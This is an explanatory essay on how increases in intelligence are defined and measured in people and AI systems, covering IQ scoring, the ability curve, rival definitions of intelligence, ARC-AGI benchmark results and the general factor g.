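# Increased cognitive ability in people and machines: what it means and how it is measured

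## Abilities, tests and scores

Cognition is the set of mental processes by which people take in, keep and use information, including attention, perception, memory, reasoning and understanding language. For more than a century, psychologists have tested people on tasks that depend on these processes, and computer scientists now run similar tests on artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People claim that cognitive ability has increased in both humans and machines. For example, a student may say that a pill makes her more intelligent before an exam, an education minister may say that an extra year of school makes a whole generation more intelligent, and the head of an AI company may say that its new model is more intelligent than the last one.

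The student compares herself with and without the drug over a few hours. The minister claims a lasting difference between pupils who had the extra year and similar pupils who did not. The third claim compares one program with the program it replaced, so nothing need have become more intelligent. Psychologists discuss the pill as cognitive enhancement, meaning an improvement of core mental capacities, but they disagree about which improvements qualify. Whichever do, anyone claiming an increase still has to say whether it was in an ability, in performance on the day, or only in a test score.

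### Ability and performance

A cognitive ability is what a person or system can do on a class of mental tasks under favourable conditions, while a performance is what that person or system did on a given occasion. Performance can easily change without a change in ability. Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, imagines a student who takes the SAT, the American college admission test, while quite ill, and takes it again when well. The score rises, but the student's intelligence may not have changed, since the second score may just be a better estimate of it. A pill that keeps a tired student awake could likewise bring her performance closer to her limit without raising that limit.

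Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, define intelligence as a person's maximal capacity, regardless of how the person typically uses it. Some people score high on formal tests but seldom use that capacity in daily life. Gignac and Szodorai cite a correlation of only about 0.45 between overall intelligence and the habit of engaging in intellectual activity, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

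Psychologists call an ability a construct, meaning something they can't observe directly and instead infer from a pattern of behaviour. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, applies the same terms to machines, with tasks as the measuring instruments and abilities as the constructs. He adds that an ability can be necessary for a task without being sufficient. Driving a car requires spatial ability, but many people with good spatial ability cannot drive.

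### Ability as a level of difficulty

The American psychologist John B. Carroll found a way to give such constructs a definite meaning, which he described in a chapter of *The Influence of Cognitive Psychology on Testing* (edited by Ronning, Glover and colleagues, 1987). If tasks of one kind are arranged from easy to hard, a person succeeds almost every time at the easy end and almost never at the hard end. Carroll measured the ability by the level of difficulty at which the person begins to fail, called the threshold. He later reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data for his survey *Human cognitive abilities* (1993).

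Carroll's clearest example is musical pitch. About 1,100 college students listened to pairs of tones and marked whether the second was higher or lower than the first. The test had ten sets of ten pairs, and the gap between the tones shrank from 30 hertz (cycles per second) in the easiest set to 0.5 hertz in the hardest. A student who heard no difference would guess right half the time, so Carroll set the threshold at 75% correct, midway between chance and a perfect score. The best listeners reached it at a gap of about 1.25 hertz, while the weakest tenth needed about 20 hertz.

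It is easy to see what makes a pitch task hard, but in most mental tests researchers have to work it out. Carroll thought this worth doing because the source of the difficulty shows what the ability is. He looked at a test in which 119 tenth-grade pupils counted the blocks in drawings of piles. Every pupil correctly counted one pile with no hidden blocks, but 39% and 19% correctly counted two piles with many hidden blocks. So the test chiefly measured the ability to picture hidden blocks, with some arithmetic mixed in, since pupils could multiply to count a regular pile.

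He also examined the verbal analogies in the SAT, which people commonly took for a test of reasoning. Even very low scorers had a fair chance of solving a simple analogy. The hard items were hard partly because they used rare words, but mostly because the rule linking the words was complex, so a test's label is weak evidence of what it measures.

Carroll's definition covers both aptitude and achievement. The threshold is defined the same way whether it comes from genes or from lessons, and Carroll wrote that an effect of education would appear as a rise in the threshold. The minister's claim can be tested in that form. But Carroll saw complications. A task may draw on more than one ability, two people may solve it by different strategies, and a pupil may pass an otherwise difficult item because a teacher happened to cover it.

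### The ability curve

A simple formula describes how success falls away around the threshold:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the ability of the person or system, b is the difficulty of the task on the same scale, and e is a constant, about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The chance approaches 100% as θ rises above b and zero as θ falls below it, which gives the curve its S shape. The version in Carroll's chapter has two more parameters, one for how steep the curve is and one for lucky guesses, but the short form is enough to show how greater ability improves results.

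Suppose that θ goes up by exactly 1.

| Task | Success before | Success after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (b about 3 above the starting θ) | 5% | about 13% | about 8 points |
| Matched (b equal to the starting θ) | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| Easy (b about 3 below the starting θ) | 95% | about 98% | about 3 points |

The gain is identical in all three rows: the odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures, are multiplied by 2.718. Yet someone who tested only on easy tasks would report an improvement of three percentage points and might call it negligible, while someone who used matched tasks would report 23. The impression also depends on how the change is expressed. An advertiser could truthfully say that the success rate on the hard task had more than doubled. An engineer who cares about reliability might note that failures on the easy task fell from 5 in 100 to about 2 in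 100, which is a large improvement if each failure has serious consequences.

The formula depends only on the difference between ability θ and difficulty b. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, so the scale has no natural zero, and calling one person "twice as able" as another on it is meaningless.

### How IQ is scored

Makers of intelligence tests also start from difficulty. They write many questions, or items, and find the difficulty of each from the proportion of people who answer it correctly. *Binet's Error* (2017) explains this in its account of the approach taken by Alfred Binet, the French pioneer of such tests. Test makers also standardise the procedure, so that everyone works under the same instructions.

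The name "intelligence quotient" comes from an early scoring method. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing a child's mental age, the age whose typical performance the child matched, by the child's actual age. Lewis Terman of Stanford University used the quotient in the Stanford-Binet scale of 1916, according to *Agreement between clinicians' and care givers' assessment of intelligence in Nigerian children* (2009). A ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120 (12 ÷ 10 × 100). The method works poorly for adults, because a 60-year-old isn't expected to solve twice as many problems as a 30-year-old.

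Modern tests still report an "intelligence quotient" but no longer calculate it by division. A scorer adds up a person's correct answers and compares the total with those of a norm group, a sample of people of similar age who took the same test. The scorer then converts the person's position in that group into a point on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15. On the widely used Wechsler tests, 68% of people therefore score between 85 and 115, as *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients* (2025) notes. The standard deviation of 15 is a convention, and some scales have used 16 and a few 24, so a person one standard deviation above average could score 115, 116 or 124, depending on the scale.

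An IQ score is therefore a rank expressed as a number. Haier contrasts it with inches and grams, where zero means none of the thing and 100 units are twice 50. A person with an IQ of 130 is in the top 2% of the population, but that doesn't mean they are 30% smarter than someone who scores 100. Equal differences in score may not reflect equal differences in ability either. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* (2018) places the scores "at best, on ordinal scales", which rank people without measuring the distances between them.

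If schooling raised every child's ability in the country by the same amount, and the publisher then drew up new norms, the average IQ would still be 100. This matters for the minister's claim, because someone could detect the change only by scoring the new children against the old norms or by comparing results on the individual test items.

### Effect sizes

Researchers who test a drug or a school reform often report the result as an effect size, which is the difference between the average scores of the treated and untreated groups divided by the standard deviation. On the IQ scale, where the standard deviation is 15 points, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is 3 points. It would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

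A 3-point gain in IQ raises a person's rank less at higher scores. Haier warns that a change from 100 to 103 is not the same as a change from 133 to 136. On the bell curve, the second change moves a person past only about six people in every thousand. The scores cannot show which change is the larger gain in ability.

Effect sizes also depend on who took part. If a trial recruits only university students, whose scores have a standard deviation of, say, 10 points, a gain of 3 points is an effect size of 0.3, compared with 0.2 if the standard deviation were 15. Every score also contains some measurement error. A 3-point gain may be noise when one person retakes a test, but an average difference of 3 points between large, randomly formed groups is good evidence that the scores changed. Whether the ability changed too is a question of validity, the psychologists' term for whether a score can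 justifiably be read as a sign of a particular attribute.

### Language models and benchmarks

The AI systems behind chatbots are mostly language models, programs that contain billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train a model by having it predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, while an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. They usually train it further on sample answers, people's ratings and problems whose solutions a computer can check. After that, the numbers normally stay fixed. The model answers a question by generating text one fragment at a time, and the computation used for this, rather than for training, is called inference compute. Developers can increase inference compute by letting the model write out long reasoning before it answers, or by allowing several attempts. The model also works inside a harness, software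 that gives it memory, instructions and tools such as web search or a way to run code. Evaluators test the model and harness together on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and commonly report the percentage of tasks solved.

That percentage measures performance, which depends on several parts of the assembly. When the head of an AI company reports a higher percentage, the model may be better, or the engineers may have written a better harness or paid for more inference compute.

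The choice of tasks matters here, as it does for the ability curve. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) looked at one fairly small model on four benchmarks that supposedly test mathematical reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, 61.8% on the easier half of a set of olympiad problems, 59.1% on GPQA, a set of science questions, and 13.3% on the harder olympiad problems. Someone who saw only the GSM8K score would think the model much more capable than someone who saw only its score on the harder olympiad problems.

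To reconcile the figures, Zhou and colleagues rated the demands of each task on 18 scales, from 0 to 5 and above, and placed the model's abilities on the same scales. This is close to Carroll's method, and they too found that failures rise along an S-shaped curve as demands increase. The model scored 4.5 for quantitative reasoning. A typical GSM8K problem demands about 2, while the hard olympiad problems reach 4 or 5 on some of the scales. The science questions required less reasoning than the easier olympiad problems, but the model made mistakes on them because they also required knowledge of the natural and applied sciences. Zhou and colleagues estimate that if the model's quantitative reasoning fell from 4.5 to 3, its GSM8K score would hardly change, but a fall to 1 would lower it sharply.

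## Definitions of general intelligence

Quantitative reasoning is one ability among many, and people who call a mind more intelligent usually mean that it would do better at mental work in general, including work on which nobody has tested it. Researchers have never agreed on how to define this broader ability. In 1986 the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked two dozen experts for a definition and received two dozen different ones, as Gignac and Szodorai recount. Four later definitions differ enough that applying them to the same pill, school year or AI model could lead to different conclusions about whether intelligence had increased.

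### A list of abilities

In 1997 the psychologist Linda Gottfredson published a statement on intelligence that 52 professors in the field had signed. They defined intelligence as the ability to "reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, comprehend complex ideas ...". This is fairly close to what people outside psychology mean by the word.

Under this definition, people who get better at all seven activities on the list become more intelligent. But the activities aren't weighted, so the definition can't be used to decide whether someone who now reasons better but learns more slowly is more intelligent overall. The list also omits attention and memory, so it's unclear whether a pill that only helped the student remember more would increase the student's intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai object that the signatories gave examples of intelligence instead of a concept that covers them, and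 that psychologists have identified many more abilities than these seven. One remedy is to combine abilities statistically, using the correlations among people's scores on different tests.

### Maximal capacity for novel goals

Gignac and Szodorai define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" using perceptual and cognitive processes. Their definition of machine intelligence is the same, except that it replaces those processes with computational algorithms.

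They also give a version that a tester can apply, with three conditions. The task must be novel, ideally so novel that the person doesn't know what type of question to expect. It must be standardised, as IQ tests are. And the scoring must be "veridical", meaning answers are right or wrong by criteria on which experts agree.

Under this definition, an increase in intelligence means succeeding at harder unfamiliar tasks than before. Practising old exam papers would not make a student more intelligent, even if it raised her mark a lot. The extra school year would count as raising intelligence only if the pupils did better on problems unlike the ones they had studied.

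Gignac and Szodorai's definition concerns the most that a person or system can do, so it leaves out reliability. A system can solve very hard problems and still get easy ones wrong. In November 2026 Google released a benchmark of 544 elementary questions to measure whether models get simple things right every time (*We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A model that became more reliable on such questions would be more useful, but its intelligence, by this definition, might not have changed.

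### Reward across all environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for a definition that would cover people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. A rank such as IQ would be unsuitable, because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude. They surveyed existing definitions and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

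An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever responds to it. Since a machine, like an animal, may not understand instructions, Legg and Hutter let the environment send a reward signal, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent guesses how many heads will come up and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. An intelligent agent would notice if the coins were heavily biased and change its guess.

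Their formula adds up an agent's success over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, treated as a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is a single environment, such as the coin game.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and that never pay out more than 1 unit of reward in total.
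- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 for complete failure up to at most 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The measure of complexity, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that can produce something, so things with more pattern have lower complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop. A long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. In the formula, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

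Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because nobody can weight infinitely many environments equally. They gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence should be preferred. IQ tests depend on the same principle. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

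Under this definition, an agent's intelligence increases whenever its expected reward across the weighted environments increases. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a series of agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that remembers which action brought reward after each observation does better, but it gets little from a game that rewards alternating between "up" and "down", because it can't relate its present action to its last one. An agent with a slightly longer memory solves that game. On a playground slide, though, it stays at the bottom for a tiny reward instead of climbing, which brings nothing for one turn and then a much larger reward on the way down. An agent that looks two steps ahead climbs the slide. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, scores below the simplest of these learners because it can only play chess, a complex environment with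 a very small weight.

In a simplified example with three environments, complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits give weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A succeeds fully in the first environment and fails in the other two, while agent B fails in the first and succeeds fully in the other two. A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375, so A is more intelligent under this definition.

But the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine, just as a recipe is shorter if the cook already knows how to make the sauce. Another machine might have a built-in command for the third environment and need a longer program for the first, so that the two environments' complexities are swapped.

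| Reference machine | Weights of the three environments | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Alternative | 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.75 |

Neither agent has changed, yet B now scores six times as high as A.

Legg and Hutter point out that a translating program can make one machine imitate another, so changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, c, to any complexity. This is negligible for a string millions of bits long, but complexity is an exponent in their formula, so a shift of c bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^c. A shift of ten bits can change it by a factor of about 1,000. The ranking of two agents is guaranteed to stay the same only if one scores more than 2^(2c) times as high as the other. In the toy case c is 2, so A would have needed more than 16 times B's score, but it had only 1.33 times.

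In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Hutter and Jan Leike later showed that an agent can score close to the maximum by following a foolish pattern of behaviour, if the reference machine favours that pattern. Such a machine gives nearly all the weight to environments in which an agent that departs from the pattern loses all further reward. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is subjective, because it depends on the choice of machine.

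Legg and Hutter had already replied that the translating program is short for reasonable machines, and a machine with one agent's habits built into it is plainly contrived. But which machines count as reasonable is a matter of judgement, and a shift of two bits was enough to reverse the result in the toy case. The reply therefore works for comparisons between a very capable agent and a hopeless one, but not for close comparisons, such as between an AI model and its successor.

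Another objection is that nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every string. Legg and Hutter call this the main drawback, but reply that a definition is not a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random. If they defined randomness by a particular set of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. This reply answers the objection that the definition is impractical well, since a tester can estimate the score from a sample of environments. It doesn't resolve the choice of reference machine, because the tester still has to decide how to weight the sample.

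### Efficiency at acquiring skills

In the coin game, an agent whose designer told it about the bias in advance would outscore one that had to discover it. Legg and Hutter's formula counts this advantage in full, but the AI researcher François Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence should discount such help. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks ...".

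Each term in Chollet's definition accounts for something that can make a comparison misleading. Suppose Ana plays a new card game well after 10 practice hands, while Ben needs 1,000 to reach the same standard. Their skill is now equal, but Chollet regards skill as only the output of intelligence. Ana learned far more efficiently because she needed less experience, meaning practice at the game. However, she may have played bridge for years, in which case part of her advantage comes from priors, the knowledge and built-in tendencies that a learner brings to a task.

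Generalisation difficulty is how much the test differs from the practice. If the hands in the final match are almost the same as Ben's practice hands, he can win by remembering them. The scope is the range of tasks the comparison covers. It matters because a person who learns card games quickly may learn languages slowly. Chollet uses human abilities as the reference for general intelligence, so he wants people and machines to start from similar priors.

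*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) expresses Chollet's definition as a ratio: the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learner needed. Intelligence increases when that ratio rises. If an AI company doubles its training data and gets a more skilful model, that alone does not show an increase. A school year would count only if it made pupils quicker to learn things that the school had not taught them. Chollet's formal version uses the same theory of program length as Legg and Hutter's formula, so nobody can compute it exactly either.

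In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker objects that they had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, whereas acquiring a skill is a process. The other doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though both accept that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai treat learning as only one of many dimensions of intelligence. A mathematician who learns new software slowly but finds proofs that nobody else can is hard to call unintelligent, and Chollet's ratio has no obvious way to account for the depth of those proofs.

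### The ARC-AGI tests

Alongside his definition, Chollet published a test now called ARC-AGI-1. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each showing a pattern before and after a hidden rule is applied, and has to apply the same rule to a new grid. To keep priors equal, the puzzles rely only on basic geometry and what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist. The small number of examples limits experience. Because each puzzle has its own rule, nobody should be able to reuse an old answer.

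*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the earlier competitions. In 2020 the winner of a public competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 solved 53.5%. In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but needs more steps of reasoning, so people spend about 300 seconds on each puzzle instead of 30. The winning team in that year's competition scored 24%.

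The foundation then came to doubt its own tests, because a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train the model on the correct solutions. The model would then have plenty of experience with puzzles that were supposed to be new to it. The foundation believes that this has happened, intentionally or not, and found a clue in the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3. The prompt gave the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI, yet the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that the tests use for those numbers.

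ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles of earlier versions with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers excluded words, numerals, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

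To check that two games were different enough, they asked whether one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate programs combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept private 110 harder games, whose mechanics overlap little with those of the public set.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. So when the foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each one, though a typical person would not solve them all.

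The score depends on efficiency. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who finished it. For each level the AI completes, the scorer divides this baseline by the AI's number of actions and squares the result. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight, and the bonus for beating the baseline is capped. The final percentage is therefore not the share of games solved. A system that finished every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline would score 63%, and so could one that matched the baseline on most levels and failed the hardest.

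When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50%. By 30 June the best verified score was still only 1.5%, by Claude Opus 4.8 (Karten, *Continual Harness*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September, scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness, a minimal set-up for comparing models from different companies (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). With a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features, it scored 99.9%. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the Standard harness (TNW, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*).

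The newest scores, in ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026, are higher still: 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The table has one figure per model and doesn't name the harness, so these scores may not be comparable with the 62.7%.

ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. Astra, using OpenAI's memory features, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Actions are the only resource the test measures, so by that measure Astra learned those levels more efficiently than the typical person who finished them.

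Chollet's ratio, however, includes much more than actions. The scorer doesn't count the model's reasoning between moves or anything it learned in training. People bring years of experience, and nobody knows how to measure that and the model's training on one scale. The ranking can also change if efficiency is measured in money instead of actions. The Standard run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game, whereas the foundation paid human players about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

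Researchers also disagree about what makes the games hard. Carroll argued that the source of a test's difficulty reveals the ability it measures. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines the scores. The foundation had concluded the opposite because a purpose-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0% to 97.1%, so the model could evidently read the grid. With the same harness, the model still scored 0% on another game, which suggests that the difficulty varies from game to game. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns more broadly that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

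### A slow expert and a quick learner

A tax adviser might be able to answer almost any question about current law but need months to master a new rule. Her trainee might know no tax law but be able to learn an unfamiliar rulebook in a week. Many people would call both of them clever, the adviser for how much she knows and the trainee for how quickly he learns.

The 52 signatories' list doesn't determine which of the two is more intelligent, since the adviser comprehends complex ideas, the trainee learns quickly, and both abilities are on it. The trainee is clearly more intelligent by Chollet's definition, because he gains more skill from less experience. Gignac and Szodorai would count the adviser's knowledge as expertise rather than intelligence, and would give both people a problem new to them. The trainee would probably do better, but their definition concerns the hardest new problem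 a person can solve, and a slow learner may solve a very hard one if she has enough time.

Under Legg and Hutter's formula, whether the adviser or the trainee scores higher depends on how much the adviser knows. If she knows only tax law, she scores poorly, as Deep Blue would. If she had ready answers for thousands of environments, including the simplest ones, she could outscore the trainee without learning anything new. He would have to learn what she already knew, though he would still get credit for learning quickly, since slow learners miss rewards along the way.

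Language models often resemble this second, broader adviser. They start with an enormous store of knowledge, which normally doesn't change after training. A new model that knows more than the old one could therefore be more intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition but not by Chollet's. The broader adviser is still the better choice for someone who needs a tax return finished by Friday, whichever definition is right.

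### Whether intelligence requires novelty

Applying their definition, Gignac and Szodorai argued in 2024 that the AI industry trained and tested its systems in ways that could be expected to produce achievement or expertise, and that the evidence for actual artificial intelligence was much weaker. They also criticized Legg and Hutter for not requiring that goals be novel. In 2026, according to The Decoder, Chollet similarly argued that general intelligence means being able to solve any new task independently, and that training for a wide range of tasks doesn't amount to it.

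The case for including novelty in a definition of general intelligence is that a high score on familiar tasks can't distinguish a system that reasons from one that has stored the answers. A system that had stored the answer to every question in an IQ test would get a perfect score, but it might fail if someone changed the questions.

Whether a goal is novel depends on what the test-taker has met before. An examiner learns little about a student's intelligence when she reproduces a proof she has already seen, but seeing it did not make her less intelligent. A system that had met every kind of problem would have no novel goals left to achieve, and it would be strange to conclude that it had no intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai could reply that a capacity is what the system would do if it met something new, whether or not it ever does. On that reading, the novelty requirement does no harm in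 the definition. It matters mainly in testing, where an examiner has to rule out recall to infer intelligence from a score.

Novelty also comes in degrees. Gignac and Szodorai illustrate objective scoring with a vocabulary question about the word "ambiguous". A test-taker may never have seen the question, but can answer it only if they have come across the word. Even the ARC-AGI-3 games use familiar ideas such as gravity and collision. A tester therefore has to state how a task differs from what the test-taker has practised, which is difficult when a developer has trained a model on much of the public internet.

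Some results since 2024 support the charge. If the foundation's suspicion about its first two tests is right, achievement on them looked like intelligence. In November 2026 ARC Prize listed Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, at 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. One would expect this pattern from a model that had learned a puzzle format, but the ARC-AGI-3 games also require a player to keep track of many moves, so their novelty may not be the only reason for the low score.

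GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules and goals of private games that differed from the published ones, using a harness that contained no strategies for them. This is good evidence that it can achieve novel goals within this kind of game, and ARC Prize considers it meaningful progress towards generalisation. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites independent researchers who attribute Astra's record scores to heavy optimisation of the prompts.

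Astra's developers also had months to study the public games before the launch. The foundation had warned in March that training on many lookalike games could raise scores without improving anything else, and an outside tester can't easily tell whether a company has done that. A high score in a format Astra's developers had never seen would be stronger evidence against the 2024 charge than the last few points on ARC-AGI-3.

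## The general factor: what correlated scores show

The abilities on Gottfredson's list have no weights. Psychologists usually calculate weights from test scores, relying on a pattern that the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904. He found that people who scored above average on one mental test tended to do so on others, even when the tests looked quite different. For example, someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than not to be better than average at remembering digits.

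Psychologists call the positive correlations among cognitive test scores the positive manifold. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the average correlation across a wide range of human tests as about 0.45 to 0.50. The correlation is moderate, so plenty of people have good memories and small vocabularies. Spearman proposed that a single variable, g for general intelligence, explained the correlations.

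### Extracting a first component

The simplest way to get a general dimension from test scores is principal component analysis. Suppose 500 people take five tests. The researcher first puts the tests on one scale by subtracting each test's mean from its scores and dividing the results by the test's standard deviation. Each test then has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, so the five together have a total variance of 5.

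Next, the researcher finds the weighted total of the five scores that spreads people out the most. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights alone would increase the spread. This weighted total is the first component, and its variance divided by 5 is its share of the total variance. The second component is the weighted total that captures the most of the remaining variance, and so on.

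If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation, r, the share follows from a short calculation. No test stands out, so each of the k tests gets the same weight, 1/√k. The variance of the unweighted sum equals the sum of every entry in the correlation table, which contains k ones (each test with itself) and k(k − 1) copies of r. Multiplying by the squared weight, 1/k, gives 1 + (k − 1)r. Dividing by the total variance, k, gives the share:

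share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

| Correlation between tests | Share with 5 tests | Share with 12 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 52% | 45% |
| 0.71 | 77% | 73% |
| 0.875 | 90% | 89% |

Five tests that all correlate at 0.4 therefore give a first component of 52%, which is within the usual human range of 40% to 60% reported in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Small sets of tests can mislead, since five completely unrelated tests still give a first component of 20% (top row).

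Researchers therefore need a rule for deciding which components to keep. In parallel analysis, a common method, they generate random scores for the same number of people and tests, then keep only the components larger than random scores would normally produce.

A principal component combines everything that makes scores vary, including lucky guesses and skills that only one test requires. Factor analysis separates these from the variance that the tests share, and strictly speaking, g is the general factor it produces. This factor usually explains a slightly smaller percentage of the total variance than the first principal component does. Some researchers instead report its percentage of the shared variance alone, so figures from different studies aren't always comparable.

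### Why a stronger factor is not a higher level

Suppose the minister's extra school year added ten points to every pupil's score on all five tests. The averages would rise by ten, but each pupil's distance from the average would stay the same. Correlations depend only on those distances, so the first component's share would still be 52%, and the general factor would be as strong as before even though every pupil had improved.

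The factor can also get stronger even when people do worse on the tests. If an illness lowered some pupils' scores on all the tests, those pupils would tend to be near the bottom on every one, which would raise the correlations while lowering the average score.

The share describes how the members of a group differ from one another, so it doesn't apply to a single person. Each person has a score on the factor, which is roughly the weighted total, and this score can rise. But a pupil who crammed vocabulary would also raise her total without improving her other abilities. Evidence of a gain in g would need to show improvement across many tests, with the largest gains on those most closely tied to g. Researchers have looked for this pattern in the effects of schooling.

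### The hierarchy of abilities

Some tests correlate more strongly than others. Vocabulary and reading scores, for instance, are more closely related to each other than to scores for mentally rotating shapes. Carroll's survey led him to propose a hierarchy with narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and g at the top. He built on the work of Raymond Cattell, who had separated fluid intelligence, used for unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, or acquired knowledge.

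Psychologists later merged these ideas and those of Cattell's student John Horn into Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. A recent version has about 16 broad abilities. Ilić and Gignac describe the seven that researchers study most.

| Broad ability | What it covers | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | Finding the missing piece of an abstract pattern (Raven's matrices) |
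| Comprehension-knowledge | Understanding and using the knowledge of one's culture | Vocabulary |
| Short-term memory | Holding a little information for up to a minute or so | Repeating a string of digits |
| Visual processing | Perceiving and manipulating shapes | Rotating an object in the mind |
| Quantitative knowledge | Knowing mathematical symbols and procedures | Arithmetic |
| Processing speed | Doing simple mental operations quickly | Comparing two shapes after a very brief glimpse |
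| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | Questions about a passage |

The hierarchy lets us say more precisely what has increased. If the student's pill only helped her repeat longer strings of digits, it improved a narrow ability, but if it helped with every kind of short-term memory task, it improved a broad one. Some psychologists think that g itself adds little to this description of abilities. Louis Thurstone and, much later, Howard Gardner objected that a single factor hides the separate abilities worth knowing about.

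### Whether g is a cause or a summary

Researchers agree that test scores correlate, but they disagree about whether the general factor, g, is something in the mind that produces the correlations or only a convenient summary of them, as a consumer price index summarises prices without setting them.

Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy that every task draws on. Arthur Jensen later suggested that it might be the speed or efficiency of the nervous system, and other researchers have linked it to a network connecting the brain's frontal and parietal regions. In all of these accounts, mental tasks rely on one shared resource, and people who have more of it tend to do better on all of them.

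In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise without a common resource. In his sampling theory, the mind has a great many small, independent elements, and each test draws on some of them. If there are 1,000 elements and each test uses a random 400, two tests will share about 160, or 40% of the elements each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.4. With five such tests, the first component would account for about 52% of the variance, even though the theory includes no general resource that some people have more of than others.

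Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, is a more structured version of this idea. It holds that a few processes, such as controlling attention, are needed for many kinds of task, while others are needed only for verbal or only for spatial ones. Weak attention can therefore hold a person back on almost any test, even if their verbal and spatial processes are good.

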